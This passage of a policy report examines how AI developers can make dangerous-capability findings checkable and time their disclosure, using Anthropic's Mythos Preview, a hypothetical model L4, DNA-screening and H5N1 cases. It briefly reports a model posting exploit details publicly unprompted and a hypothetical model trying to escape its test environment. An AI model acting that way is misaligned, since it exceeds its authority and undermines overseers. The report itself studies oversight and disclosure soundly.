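Anthropic has hired six security firms to check findings before it reports them. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), according to the dashboard. Their confirmation is much stronger evidence than a hash because the firms try to reproduce each flaw.

However, the percentage counts a finding as confirmed if the flaw is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The firms had also seen only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Nearly two-thirds of the flaws reported to maintainers, 3,225 of 5,087, went out without this independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

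Agreement about severity also depends on which findings one counts. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 89% of 198 cases, and extrapolated from this to more than a thousand further critical flaws. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had assessed a larger sample of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They found 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. In the November figures, exact agreement was 88% for 1,868 findings in the ledger, but the firms agreed with only 170 of the 302 "critical" ratings.

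Maintainers are a more independent check than hired firms, since they gain nothing from agreeing with Anthropic and have to do the repairs. They have been less impressed than the firms. Garrity compared ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic says that maintainers apply project rules that Claude doesn't know. That may explain much of the gap, but those rules usually reflect how people use the software.

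Garrity also writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received five findings. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Five cases are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands, but they are a good reason to ask maintainers as well as contractors.

### Outside testers and a safe sample

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview was more dangerous than other models, which none of these reviewers did. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models", with a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic reports that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks from start to finish.

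The institute's test result is probably the best public evidence for withholding the model. The institute has run similar tests on AI models since 2023, and it could publish this result without revealing any unpatched flaws. It tested the model on simulated networks, so the result doesn't show how many real companies the model could break into. The result also doesn't show whether Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws is correct.

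Some of Glasswing's partners provided another kind of confirmation. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Glasswing's original confidentiality terms made such confirmation harder, and it is weak evidence if partners need the developer's permission to disagree. Gizmodo reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected in a letter to Anthropic that no contract should bar an organisation from warning others.

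A developer can also publish a small, already harmless part of the evidence. Carlini and colleagues described several patched flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. To show how well the model wrote attacks, they gave it 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. The researchers published two of these attacks, both for flaws patched over a year earlier.

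Readers can check such a sample completely, but because the developer chooses it, readers also need to know how large the original set was and how the developer selected from it. Here Anthropic gave the numbers 100 and 40, but only "more than half" for the successes, and said it picked the two that best showed the model's abilities. For unknown flaws, the safest examples were also the least impressive, since Carlini and colleagues could discuss only the simplest attacks.

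A developer can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous skill on a harmless problem. In July, Anthropic published new cryptography results that it said Mythos Preview had produced largely on its own. One was an attack on a version of AES, a very common encryption method, weakened to seven of its ten rounds. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack is impractical and that no software in use has to change. Anthropic could therefore release the papers and the materials needed to reproduce the work immediately. The results show that the model can do advanced cryptography research, but not that it can break into a bank's computer systems.

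### The charge of marketing

Some security specialists thought the announcement was an advertisement. flyingpenguin's *Cartel or Not?*, a post on a security blog, points out that Anthropic withheld the model, judged its own evidence and controlled the disclosure process. It also gave its partners $100 million in credits to use the model, which cost five times as much as its predecessor. On this view, "too dangerous to release" is a sales pitch, and a company that had found a real emergency would have patched the flaws quietly and published afterwards. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* adds that the model's 244-page system card, which describes Anthropic's tests, doesn't give the number of previously unknown flaws or the rate of false alarms.

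Critics also point to Anthropic's main public example, an attack on a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* reports that AISLE, a security company, gave the flaw to eight freely available models and all eight detected it. Calif.io had used the older Opus 4.6 to write two working attacks in about four hours. Vidoc Security tried the other patched cases, and its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) concludes that the building blocks were already available outside Glasswing, although making them work reliably "remains the real moat".

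The blog suspected that an earlier model had found the FreeBSD flaw, but corrected this after Nicholas Carlini wrote to its author that he had used Mythos Preview. Carlini also said that Anthropic meant to demonstrate the model's ability to write the attack, not to spot the flaw. That answers the AISLE result but not the Calif.io one. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance to write the attack and Mythos Preview did not. Calif.io also started from a flaw that FreeBSD had already announced.

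These reproductions show that the published sample was weak evidence for a unique danger, but not that the withheld evidence was weak too. The UK institute's comparison of models suggests there was a real difference. The decision to give large software makers early access also has independent support from *Schneier on Security*, which calls it sensible because it lets them patch before attackers catch up.

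Anthropic benefited from the publicity. Fortune (2026) reports that it released Fable 5, its first model of this class for the general public, on 9 June, just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares on the stock market. The timing fits the critics' story, but Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards. A commercial motive doesn't make Anthropic's claims false, but readers should give little weight to those based on evidence only Anthropic could see, such as its estimate of how many critical flaws were still waiting for review.

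The critics could make their case partly because Anthropic had published so much. Garrity needed the ledger to count the late entries, and nobody could have tried to reproduce the FreeBSD example if it had not been published. A developer that publishes nothing checkable will look better in the short run, which journalists should remember when they compare a company that admits errors with one that discloses nothing.

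### When the evidence is a model's behaviour

These methods work best for software flaws because a reader can eventually run the attack and see whether it crashes the program, without trusting whoever supplied the evidence. Carlini and colleagues mention that an earlier model sent Mozilla 112 reports of memory errors in Firefox, and that every one was real because a standard tool can detect such errors almost perfectly.

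Nobody has such a tool for model misbehaviour. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that during Anthropic's testing, the model posted details of an exploit to several obscure public websites without being asked. The April hashes cover only bugs and exploits, so this claim rests on Anthropic's own description. Publishing the test log would help, but a developer could have edited it or given the model an instruction that readers can't see.

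Descriptions of behaviour also contain honest mistakes. The day after the announcement, Anthropic removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) because it came from Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview. Two days later it corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on whether the model might act against its developer's wishes. The first version could be read as saying that Anthropic had tried to defeat its whole monitoring system, when it had tried to defeat only one important part. Hashes of the original documents would have matched despite these errors.

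A hash commitment is still useful if the developer makes it early enough. Suppose Larch wants to know how often L4 tries to leave its test environment. Before starting, Larch can commit to the test plan, including the number of runs and what will count as an attempt. If it then reports 3 attempts in 200 runs, readers can later check that it didn't pick the most alarming 200 of 2,000 runs or change the definition afterwards.

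Larch should divide each log into sections and hash each section separately, with its own random string. If it hashes a log as a whole, removing a dangerous passage later will break the match for the entire log. With separate hashes, it can publish everything except the passage that shows how L4 got out, and readers can see how much is missing.

The commitment can't show that L4 behaved this way, so somebody else has to run the model. Larch has to keep an exact copy, because retraining L4 to remove the behaviour would also destroy the best evidence of it. If Larch publishes a hash of the weights at the start, the UK institute can confirm that it has received the same version.

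Even then, a rare behaviour may not reappear. If L4 tries to escape in 1.5% of runs, the institute has about a 47% chance of seeing no attempt in 50 runs (0.985^50) and about a 5% chance in 200 runs. The institute should therefore report how many runs it did, and nobody should treat a short test without an incident as a refutation.

Outside reviewers can also read the logs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did this when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Reviewing logs is harder than checking software flaws because reviewers have to judge what the model was trying to do, and careful reviewers may disagree. Publishing their criteria and how often they disagree would help the public more than a single figure for "confirmed" cases.

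Other developers could also run the same test on their own models, perhaps through the pilot in which Anthropic and others warn each other of risks. If a competitor's model behaves the same way, the public no longer has to rely on one company's account. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the two companies may have trained their models differently.

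## Setting the date for release

Larch has promised to publish its report on 5 April 2027, and its hash commitment will let readers check that the report hasn't changed in the meantime. But the hash can't make Larch publish. If Larch misses the date, readers will know it broke its promise, and they still won't have the report.

### Nobody outside can enforce the deadline

A disclosure deadline for a software flaw works because the finder can publish without the vendor's permission, even though the vendor may prefer silence. When an AI developer pauses because of its own test result, it is usually both finder and vendor, since it ran the test, keeps the logs, and has to build the safeguards. It can therefore extend its own deadline without asking anyone. The evidence that deadlines make vendors patch faster comes from cases in which someone else could publish, so it is of little use in predicting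 the effect of a deadline that a developer sets for itself.

Software companies are in a similar position when they find flaws in their own products. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Nobody outside Mozilla sets that period, but the delay does little harm because users can already install the fix. Larch has no equivalent fix for L4's general hacking ability.

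There are exceptions. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak can publish it, much as someone who finds a software vulnerability can, unless a contract forbids it. An employee could leak the evidence, at some personal risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would have Larch's logs, but it depends too much on developers' goodwill to be a reliable enforcer.

CPANSec, a volunteer security group for the Perl programming language, is a better model for an AI pause. When CPANSec confirms a flaw in a developer's code, it assigns a CVE number, tells the developer, and sets a date on which it will publish the CVE record. The developer can ask for more time, but CPANSec already has the details and can publish them without the developer's cooperation.

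An outside body that held a second copy of Larch's evidence could play the same role, provided it had a written right to publish. Larch should grant that right before it runs the tests, because it will have much more reason to refuse once it has seen an alarming result.

### Four rules for ending an embargo

The simplest rule is a fixed date. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, used one in August 2026 for GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. It published the model's test scores without waiting, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai withheld a model rather than evidence, but a developer could apply the same rule to a report.

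Two weeks gave Z.ai's partners very little time. In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, the partners had time to write a typical patch but not to get users to install it. The true average is probably longer, because the reported one leaves out flaws that haven't been patched yet.

A developer can game a fixed release date by choosing one a year away or just after a share sale. Postponing the date once it is set is harder to do unnoticed. The developer can also meet the date but publish a report with almost nothing in it, so when it sets the date it should also say what the report will contain. For an honest developer, the main problem is that the repairs may not be finished by the date.

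A developer can instead promise to publish when named safeguards are in place. Anthropic did something like this in May, when it said it would provide much more detail about Mythos Preview's findings once patches were "widely deployed". It didn't define "widely" or give a date.

A more precise condition would help, but the developer still controls the pace of the work. If Larch has to show that its safeguards stop 99 of 100 attacks, it can decide when to ask for the test and how many engineers to assign to the job. If Larch also can't resume training until it publishes, it has a reason to finish sooner, because every month of delay costs it money. It no longer has that reason if it abandons L4 and moves its staff to another model.

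Another possible rule is to publish when rivals reach the same capability, since secrecy then protects very little. But "the same capability" is hard to define, so a developer can justify waiting by pointing to one test on which the rival does worse, or declare a match early to get publicity. Rivals may also keep their results secret. Even if everyone is honest, defenders get the evidence only when a second model can already carry out the attack, which is too late for them to prepare. A rival's progress is a good reason to end a delay early, but a poor basis for setting the planned release date.

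The last option combines a condition with a final date that only an outside body can extend. Larch would publish when its safeguards were ready or on 5 April, whichever came first, unless it persuaded the body that it needed longer. Larch could still game this rule by choosing a friendly body, exaggerating the danger, or asking for one short extension after another. Limiting the total extension would help prevent repeated requests, as would publishing the reason for each extension. The body should also have to actively approve any extension, so that the evidence is published if the body does nothing.

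CPANSec is more flexible. It calls its default period "a recommendation, not a hard deadline" and encourages authors to ask for more time. That is reasonable for volunteer maintainers, but a well-funded AI company should have to make a stronger case for an extension.

### Deadlines when AI finds thousands of flaws

Even with an outside enforcer, a deadline is less useful if the people making the repairs can't keep up. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 5,087 flaws that the company had reported to maintainers of 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of these reports (71%), and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the flaws (about 12%).

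The 12% understates the share of older reports that maintainers have patched, because Anthropic keeps sending new ones. Nine of the ten newest ledger entries that day were dated 31 October and were already with maintainers, who had had only a couple of days to respond. If half of the 5,087 reports were less than 90 days old and none of those had a patch yet, the share patched among the older half would be 25%.

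The dashboard doesn't divide the reports by age, so outsiders can't calculate the real share that has been patched, but Anthropic's May update gives a rough upper limit. By 22 May the company had sent maintainers at least 1,129 reports, counting only those that went out without an independent check. Even if all 629 known patches were for those reports, only 56% of them would have had a known patch after more than five months. By comparison, vendors took 90 days or less to fix 85% of the flaws that Google Project Zero reported.

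That comparison is unfair to the maintainers in some ways. Unchecked reports include false alarms, which need no patch, and Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. Anthropic may also miss fixes that some maintainers make without announcing them. Project Zero mostly deals with large companies, whereas many of Anthropic's reports go to volunteers. But Anthropic said in May that the low number of patches partly reflected a "genuine problem", which was that it was adding to the load on an already overloaded system.

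The backlog weakens the threat behind a deadline. Project Zero can credibly threaten to publish unfixed flaws because it seldom has to. If Anthropic published every overdue report on day 90, it might give attackers hundreds of unpatched flaws at once. Maintainers know Anthropic has good reason not to do this, so the threat puts little pressure on them.

Overload also causes leaks. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, wrote in April that his teams' processes were "bursting at the seams". He said that handling so many reports in private was causing more accidents that broke embargoes before the fixes were ready.

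Several projects have shortened their disclosure deadlines. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August 2026. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that most GNOME maintainers who fix a flaw during the embargo do so in the first 30 days. The other 60 days therefore kept users uninformed while producing relatively few extra fixes. CPANSec cut its default from 28 days to 14 in April because it believes attackers can now find the same flaws with the same tools.

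Very short embargoes already exist in software security. Openwall runs a private mailing list on which Linux distributors prepare fixes before publication. It recorded 44 embargoes from January to July 2025, which lasted about 7 days on average and 20 days at most. But those embargoes often covered only the last stage, when a patch existed and distributors had to release it together, so they don't show that a week is enough to write a patch.

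### Whether embargoes still protect anyone

The argument behind these changes began on a public security mailing list on 28 April, when Stanley (2026) asked in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* whether there was still any point in embargoing a flaw found with a large language model. If one researcher can find the flaw by asking a model, an attacker can presumably do the same. He also worried that AI companies train on their users' conversations, so a maintainer who used a chatbot to write a fix might help the next user find the flaw.

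Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, answered that embargoes now harm security because users stay exposed while the project waits. He doesn't think attackers need the best models, since a determined person can run a small model several times and help it investigate further. In many cases he had already stopped using embargoes, and instead released fixes quickly and left revealing details out of their descriptions.

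In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public, according to a message quoted in Peisach's *Documentation* (2026). The project's rules now largely follow this proposal. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. It also asks them not to publish the code that triggers the bug, but to send it privately if a maintainer wants it. Linux has therefore kept a form of staged disclosure but removed most of the delay before the first stage.

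Greg Dahlman defended embargoes in the same April discussion. He argued that publishing early doesn't get a flaw fixed any faster, and that constant emergencies slow developers down by making them switch between tasks. He also thought the cost of discovery mattered, because a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer is effectively public, while one that Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars to find may not be.

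In reply to the claim about speed, Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant, pointed out that working in secret also takes effort and can itself delay a patch. Stanley added that a public report lets more of the community help, but he decided to keep using embargoes where necessary and reminded colleagues to avoid unnecessary ones.

Much of this disagreement is about the chance, *q*, that an attacker finds the same flaw on a given day. If *q* stays constant, the chance that the flaw is still secret after *t* days is (1 − *q*)^*t*. With *q* at 5%, that chance is about 49% after 14 days and 1% after 90, so a 90-day embargo is almost useless. With *q* at 0.1%, it is still 91% after 90 days. Both values of *q* are only illustrations, but Tarreau's experience suggests that 5% is closer for ordinary flaws in popular code, while Dahlman's point about cost suggests that some flaws are still near 0.1%.

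Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks most flaws have moved into the first group. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that attackers don't need to read a disclosure when they can ask their own model, and that the hard part for both sides is now working out which reports are real. In the same post, he accepts a reader's objection that extremely severe flaws will still need special treatment.

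AI also makes it easier to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a restricted model, 18 recent Firefox patches, and it produced 8 working attacks without human help. It produced another 8 from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. According to the summary of an October study in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, also turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already visible in Firefox's public code, but users hadn't yet received them.

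People can also spot quiet fixes. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes a case in May in which a developer fixed a serious Linux flaw in the open and hoped nobody would notice its significance for a few days. Somebody noticed and said so publicly, which ended the embargo. Quiet fixes also have a drawback for defenders. Yves-Alexis Perez objected to Tarreau's approach because companies that build on Linux may miss an important fix if nobody tells them it concerns security.

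The usual wait of 30 or 45 days between releasing a patch and publishing the full details therefore protects users less than it used to. It still stops attackers who wouldn't spend $1,000 or don't know how to use the tools. But a project can no longer assume that its users are safe during the wait, and it should put more effort into getting the patch installed quickly than into hiding what the patch does.

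These arguments apply directly to the controller flaw that L4 found. They apply less well to L4's ability to break into networks unaided, because an attacker can't reproduce that by asking an ordinary chatbot the same question. Another developer has to build a comparable model first, which takes months and a lot of money. The exception is a capability that a cheap technique can also bring out in released models.

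### How long until somebody else has the capability

Rediscovery limits how long an embargo is useful. Once people who might misuse a capability can get it elsewhere, secrecy mainly keeps defenders and the public uninformed. The findings should be released before that point, because defenders need the evidence some time before attackers have the model.

Open-weight models matter most when setting the date, because nobody can recall them once they are out. AISI treats the time by which open models lag behind closed ones as preparation time for defenders. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

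The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, but the simulated attack is closer to what L4 did.

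Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made a similar estimate in October, putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on its index of hacking skills. On its index of general ability, it found an average gap of four months from January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, judging from private tests that developers can't prepare for. If so, the four-month gap could be closer to eight. Valsorda guessed in June that open models would need only one to three months to match the best models at finding flaws, but he gave no measurements.

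The gap also depends on the task. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Axios reports that it trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. The Decoder describes a joint British and American evaluation that also found Kimi K3, another open-weight model, far behind the leading US models on the hardest attacks. A developer that relied on a single average gap could easily set the wrong ceiling for its own finding.

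Rivals with closed models can catch up much faster. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability from two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A closed rival with good safeguards is less dangerous than an open model, but its arrival shows that the capability is no longer limited to one company.

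None of these estimates measures exactly what Larch needs to know. They measure the time between public releases, but L4 is unreleased, and a rival may have a similar model that it hasn't announced. They cover only hacking or general ability, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so they shouldn't be applied to a finding about biology. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI says its results don't predict how soon open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The ceiling could also suddenly fall to zero if a thief stole L4's weights or a jailbreak gave the public access to a similar closed model.

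### One pause under four rules

Larch's pause shows how much the choice of rule matters. The timetable below rests on these assumptions:

- Larch makes the finding on 7 January 2027 and pauses on 11 January.
- The manufacturer releases a patch for the controller on 8 March. Half of the water companies have installed it by 5 April, and three-quarters by 22 April.
- If Larch works at full speed, the UK institute confirms its new safeguards on 31 May.
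- A closed model from a rival matches L4 on 12 April, and the rival says so. An open-weight model does so on 7 July, six months after the finding.
- Larch doesn't know the rivals' dates in advance. It uses AISI's range and counts from the date of the finding, which puts the first open-weight match between 7 May and 7 August.

To follow the fourth rule, Larch has given a second copy of the evidence to a non-profit that needs nothing from Larch. The non-profit may extend the final date of 5 April once, by up to four weeks.

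| Rule | Publication if Larch acts in good faith | How Larch could delay or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 5 April | Choose October at the start, or publish very little in April |
| Named safeguards | 31 May | Ask for the confirming test only in September |
| Rivals catch up | 12 April if closed models count, otherwise 7 July | Dispute that the rival's model is equivalent |
| Condition with a final date | 22 April | Exaggerate the danger to get the full extension, to 3 May |

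With a fixed date, the report comes out four weeks after the patch, when half the water companies are still exposed. Larch could leave the controller's details out of the report, but it couldn't delay the rest even briefly without breaking its promise.

Waiting for safeguards would delay release until 31 May, after the earliest date Larch should expect a comparable open-weight model. Waiting also makes little sense for most of the report, because safeguards on L4 don't make those parts safer to publish. If Larch delays the confirming test until September, the public will get the evidence about two months after anyone can download a similar model.

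If Larch waits for an open-weight rival before publishing, water companies will read the evidence on the same day that attackers get the tool. Counting closed rivals gives a better date here, but only because a closed rival happened to announce its result. If it had not, Larch could have kept waiting until July.

Under the last rule, Larch asks the non-profit for four more weeks because its safeguards aren't ready. The non-profit rejects that reason but grants 17 days to give water companies 45 days after the patch. Even the longest possible extension would end on 3 May, four days before the earliest expected open-weight match. This is the best result of the four, but it depends on the non-profit having the evidence and being free to publish it. Otherwise, Larch would do better to promise a fixed date, because the public can at least see when it breaks one.

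The non-profit should also be able to bring the date forward. Suppose a rival releases an open-weight model with L4's abilities on 1 March, a week before the patch. Water companies would need to know what they are facing immediately, rather than in April as scheduled. The non-profit could publish the test results that day and withhold only the controller's flaw until the manufacturer had patched it.

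## Publishing the evidence in stages

Parts of Larch's evidence are still dangerous on 22 April 2027, the release date the non-profit approved. A quarter of the water companies haven't installed the controller's patch, and no patch exists for L4's general skill at breaking into networks. Larch can publish most of its report that day but should hold some parts back longer, and a few may never be safe to release.

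### What Larch would release

In January, Larch sorted its finding into four levels to decide what the announcement could reveal. For the final release, it has to ask who could use each part, and for what.

| Stage | Contents | Who can use it for defence | Who can use it for attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary (22 April) | L4 broke into copies of water treatment networks; four of its seven successes relied on common setup mistakes | Water companies, regulators, anyone who runs similar equipment | Few people, though it does point to a target |
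| Test designs and scores (22 April) | How Larch built the networks, how much time and help L4 had, what counted as success, the result of every attempt | Other AI developers, outside testers, critics of the claim | Someone training a model to attack such networks |
| Methods (restricted at first) | The prompts, software tools and extra training that Larch used | Rival developers testing their own models, researchers who build safeguards | Anyone with access to a similar model |
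| Material that may never be public | Working exploits for equipment that nobody will patch; the copy of L4 kept for retesting | The manufacturer and a few official testers | Anyone who obtains it |

Water companies mainly need the summary. They learn from it that the patch alone won't protect them, because most of L4's successes didn't depend on the controller's flaw. Larch should write the summary so that a small company with no security staff can act on it.

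Critics need the test designs, because a result of 7 out of 10 means little unless they know whether anyone was defending the network and how often a person helped the model. Larch can describe the networks without publishing working copies. Someone could train a model to attack published copies, and later models might see the test during training, which would make their scores meaningless. Outside testers can still get the copies privately.

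The methods are harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts, because a rival developer needs the same prompts to test its model that an attacker would need to misuse it. Probably only a few dozen teams have a good defensive use for the methods, so restricting access does little harm at first. The restriction is no longer justified once the methods stop working on available models or become common knowledge.

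Some exploits have no sensible release date. Industrial controllers can stay in service for decades, often long after the manufacturer stops supporting them. If Larch has an exploit for one of these controllers, it should say it doesn't plan to publish the exploit, instead of promising to publish it "later".

### The Paraphrase Project

The fullest use of this kind of staged release outside software began with a gap in the screening of DNA orders. Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which use software to screen orders for sequences linked to toxins or dangerous microbes. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wrote a confidential study of whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. They gave thousands of redesigned versions of ricin, a well-known toxin,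 to two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The sequences passed the suppliers' screening, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. The researchers used computer predictions to judge whether the redesigned proteins might still work.

Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and adopted the approach that computer emergency response teams use for software flaws. The team also had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal, whose company makes screening software, and his colleagues reasoned that they could include anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. That is a good test of how much a person would learn from being told, but not of whether they would keep the secret or could help with the repair.

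The information then spread in steps:

| Date | Who learned of it | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 onwards | Two DNA suppliers, then trusted contacts, some of them in government | The confidential study |
| About July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the DNA suppliers' industry body | The vulnerability, details of the patches and where to get the updated software |
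| December 2024 | The public | A preliminary paper with many details left out |
| 2 October 2025 | The public | The paper in *Science*, with more of the data |
| After publication | Approved applicants | Restricted data and software |

In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says that the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. The early patches showed that the software could catch altered ricin, but the team didn't know whether they would work for anything else, so it extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins). Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the confidential work on the problem and its repair took 10 months.

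The team tested four screening tools. Before the patches, results varied widely, and Wittmann recalls that in some cases a tool flagged barely any of the sequences that mattered. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reports that after the patches, the tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work like the originals. The final version, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), also describes greatly improved detection. However, some tools may perform well below the 97% average, and each supplier's protection depends on the tool it has chosen.

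Some later evidence suggests that the repair has held. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026) reports a harder test of the patched tools, using short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four tools performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The paper also cites a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggested that current design tools may not be able to make a protein that both works and escapes the updated software. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this type of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, so they regard the patches as a way to gain time.

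The repair took much less time than deciding what to publish. Wittmann says the team wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding how to release it responsibly. Larch couldn't wait that long, because anyone may be able to download a comparable model within months.

### Access through a non-profit

Most of the delay came from conflicting advice. Some experts wanted full publication so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build better defences, while others thought nobody should ever share such information. When the authors submitted a version without the most sensitive details, the reviewers for *Science* asked for some of those details.

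The researchers then asked how much each piece of data would help someone who already had the free design tools. Much of it would make no real difference, so they put it back into the paper. They restricted three separate tiers of material: the redesigned sequences, the record of which ones the screening had caught, and the software that produced the sequences.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at IBBIS, says that most people with a legitimate reason should get access. Applicants who don't belong to a recognised institution can explain why, and IBBIS gives those it rejects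 its reasons and lets them respond.

That flexibility matters because affiliation is easy to check but a poor measure of who can help. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies tiered access to the AI tools themselves. It recommends setting the tier by a tool's risk and balancing security against fair access.

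Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, and the terms allow another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. They also provide for declassifying material once the risk falls. An AI developer could copy all of this, which would make it less likely that a coordinator loses its funding while holding secret evidence.

The gatekeeper's independence needs more care in an AI case. Alexanian co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft paid for the endowment. These ties probably did little harm, because Microsoft had found a weakness in other companies' software and had no obvious reason to keep critics out. Larch would have one, since a critic who read its methods might conclude that L4 was less impressive than Larch had claimed, or that Larch had been careless. Larch's staff should have no vote on applications, and the gatekeeper should publish how many it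 receives and refuses. The confidentiality terms should also let readers publish their conclusions, including that the finding is wrong, as long as they don't reveal restricted details.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

More than a decade earlier, during a public pause, biologists had tried to publish a dangerous finding without its details. The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infected people and didn't spread easily between them, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human influenza. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The story drew heavy press coverage, in which Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you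 can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel, to review both papers. On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's nonbinding advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In the same statement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the government said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need.

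On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on some H5N1 research. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the pause covered work that would make the virus spread more easily among mammals, and experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research could continue. The public knew what the teams had found and which work had stopped, but couldn't read the evidence.

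The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting of 22 participants in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and concluded that redaction wouldn't work in this case. Most preferred to publish everything after a delay, and the group wanted the pause to continue. Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, and Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, didn't support full publication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

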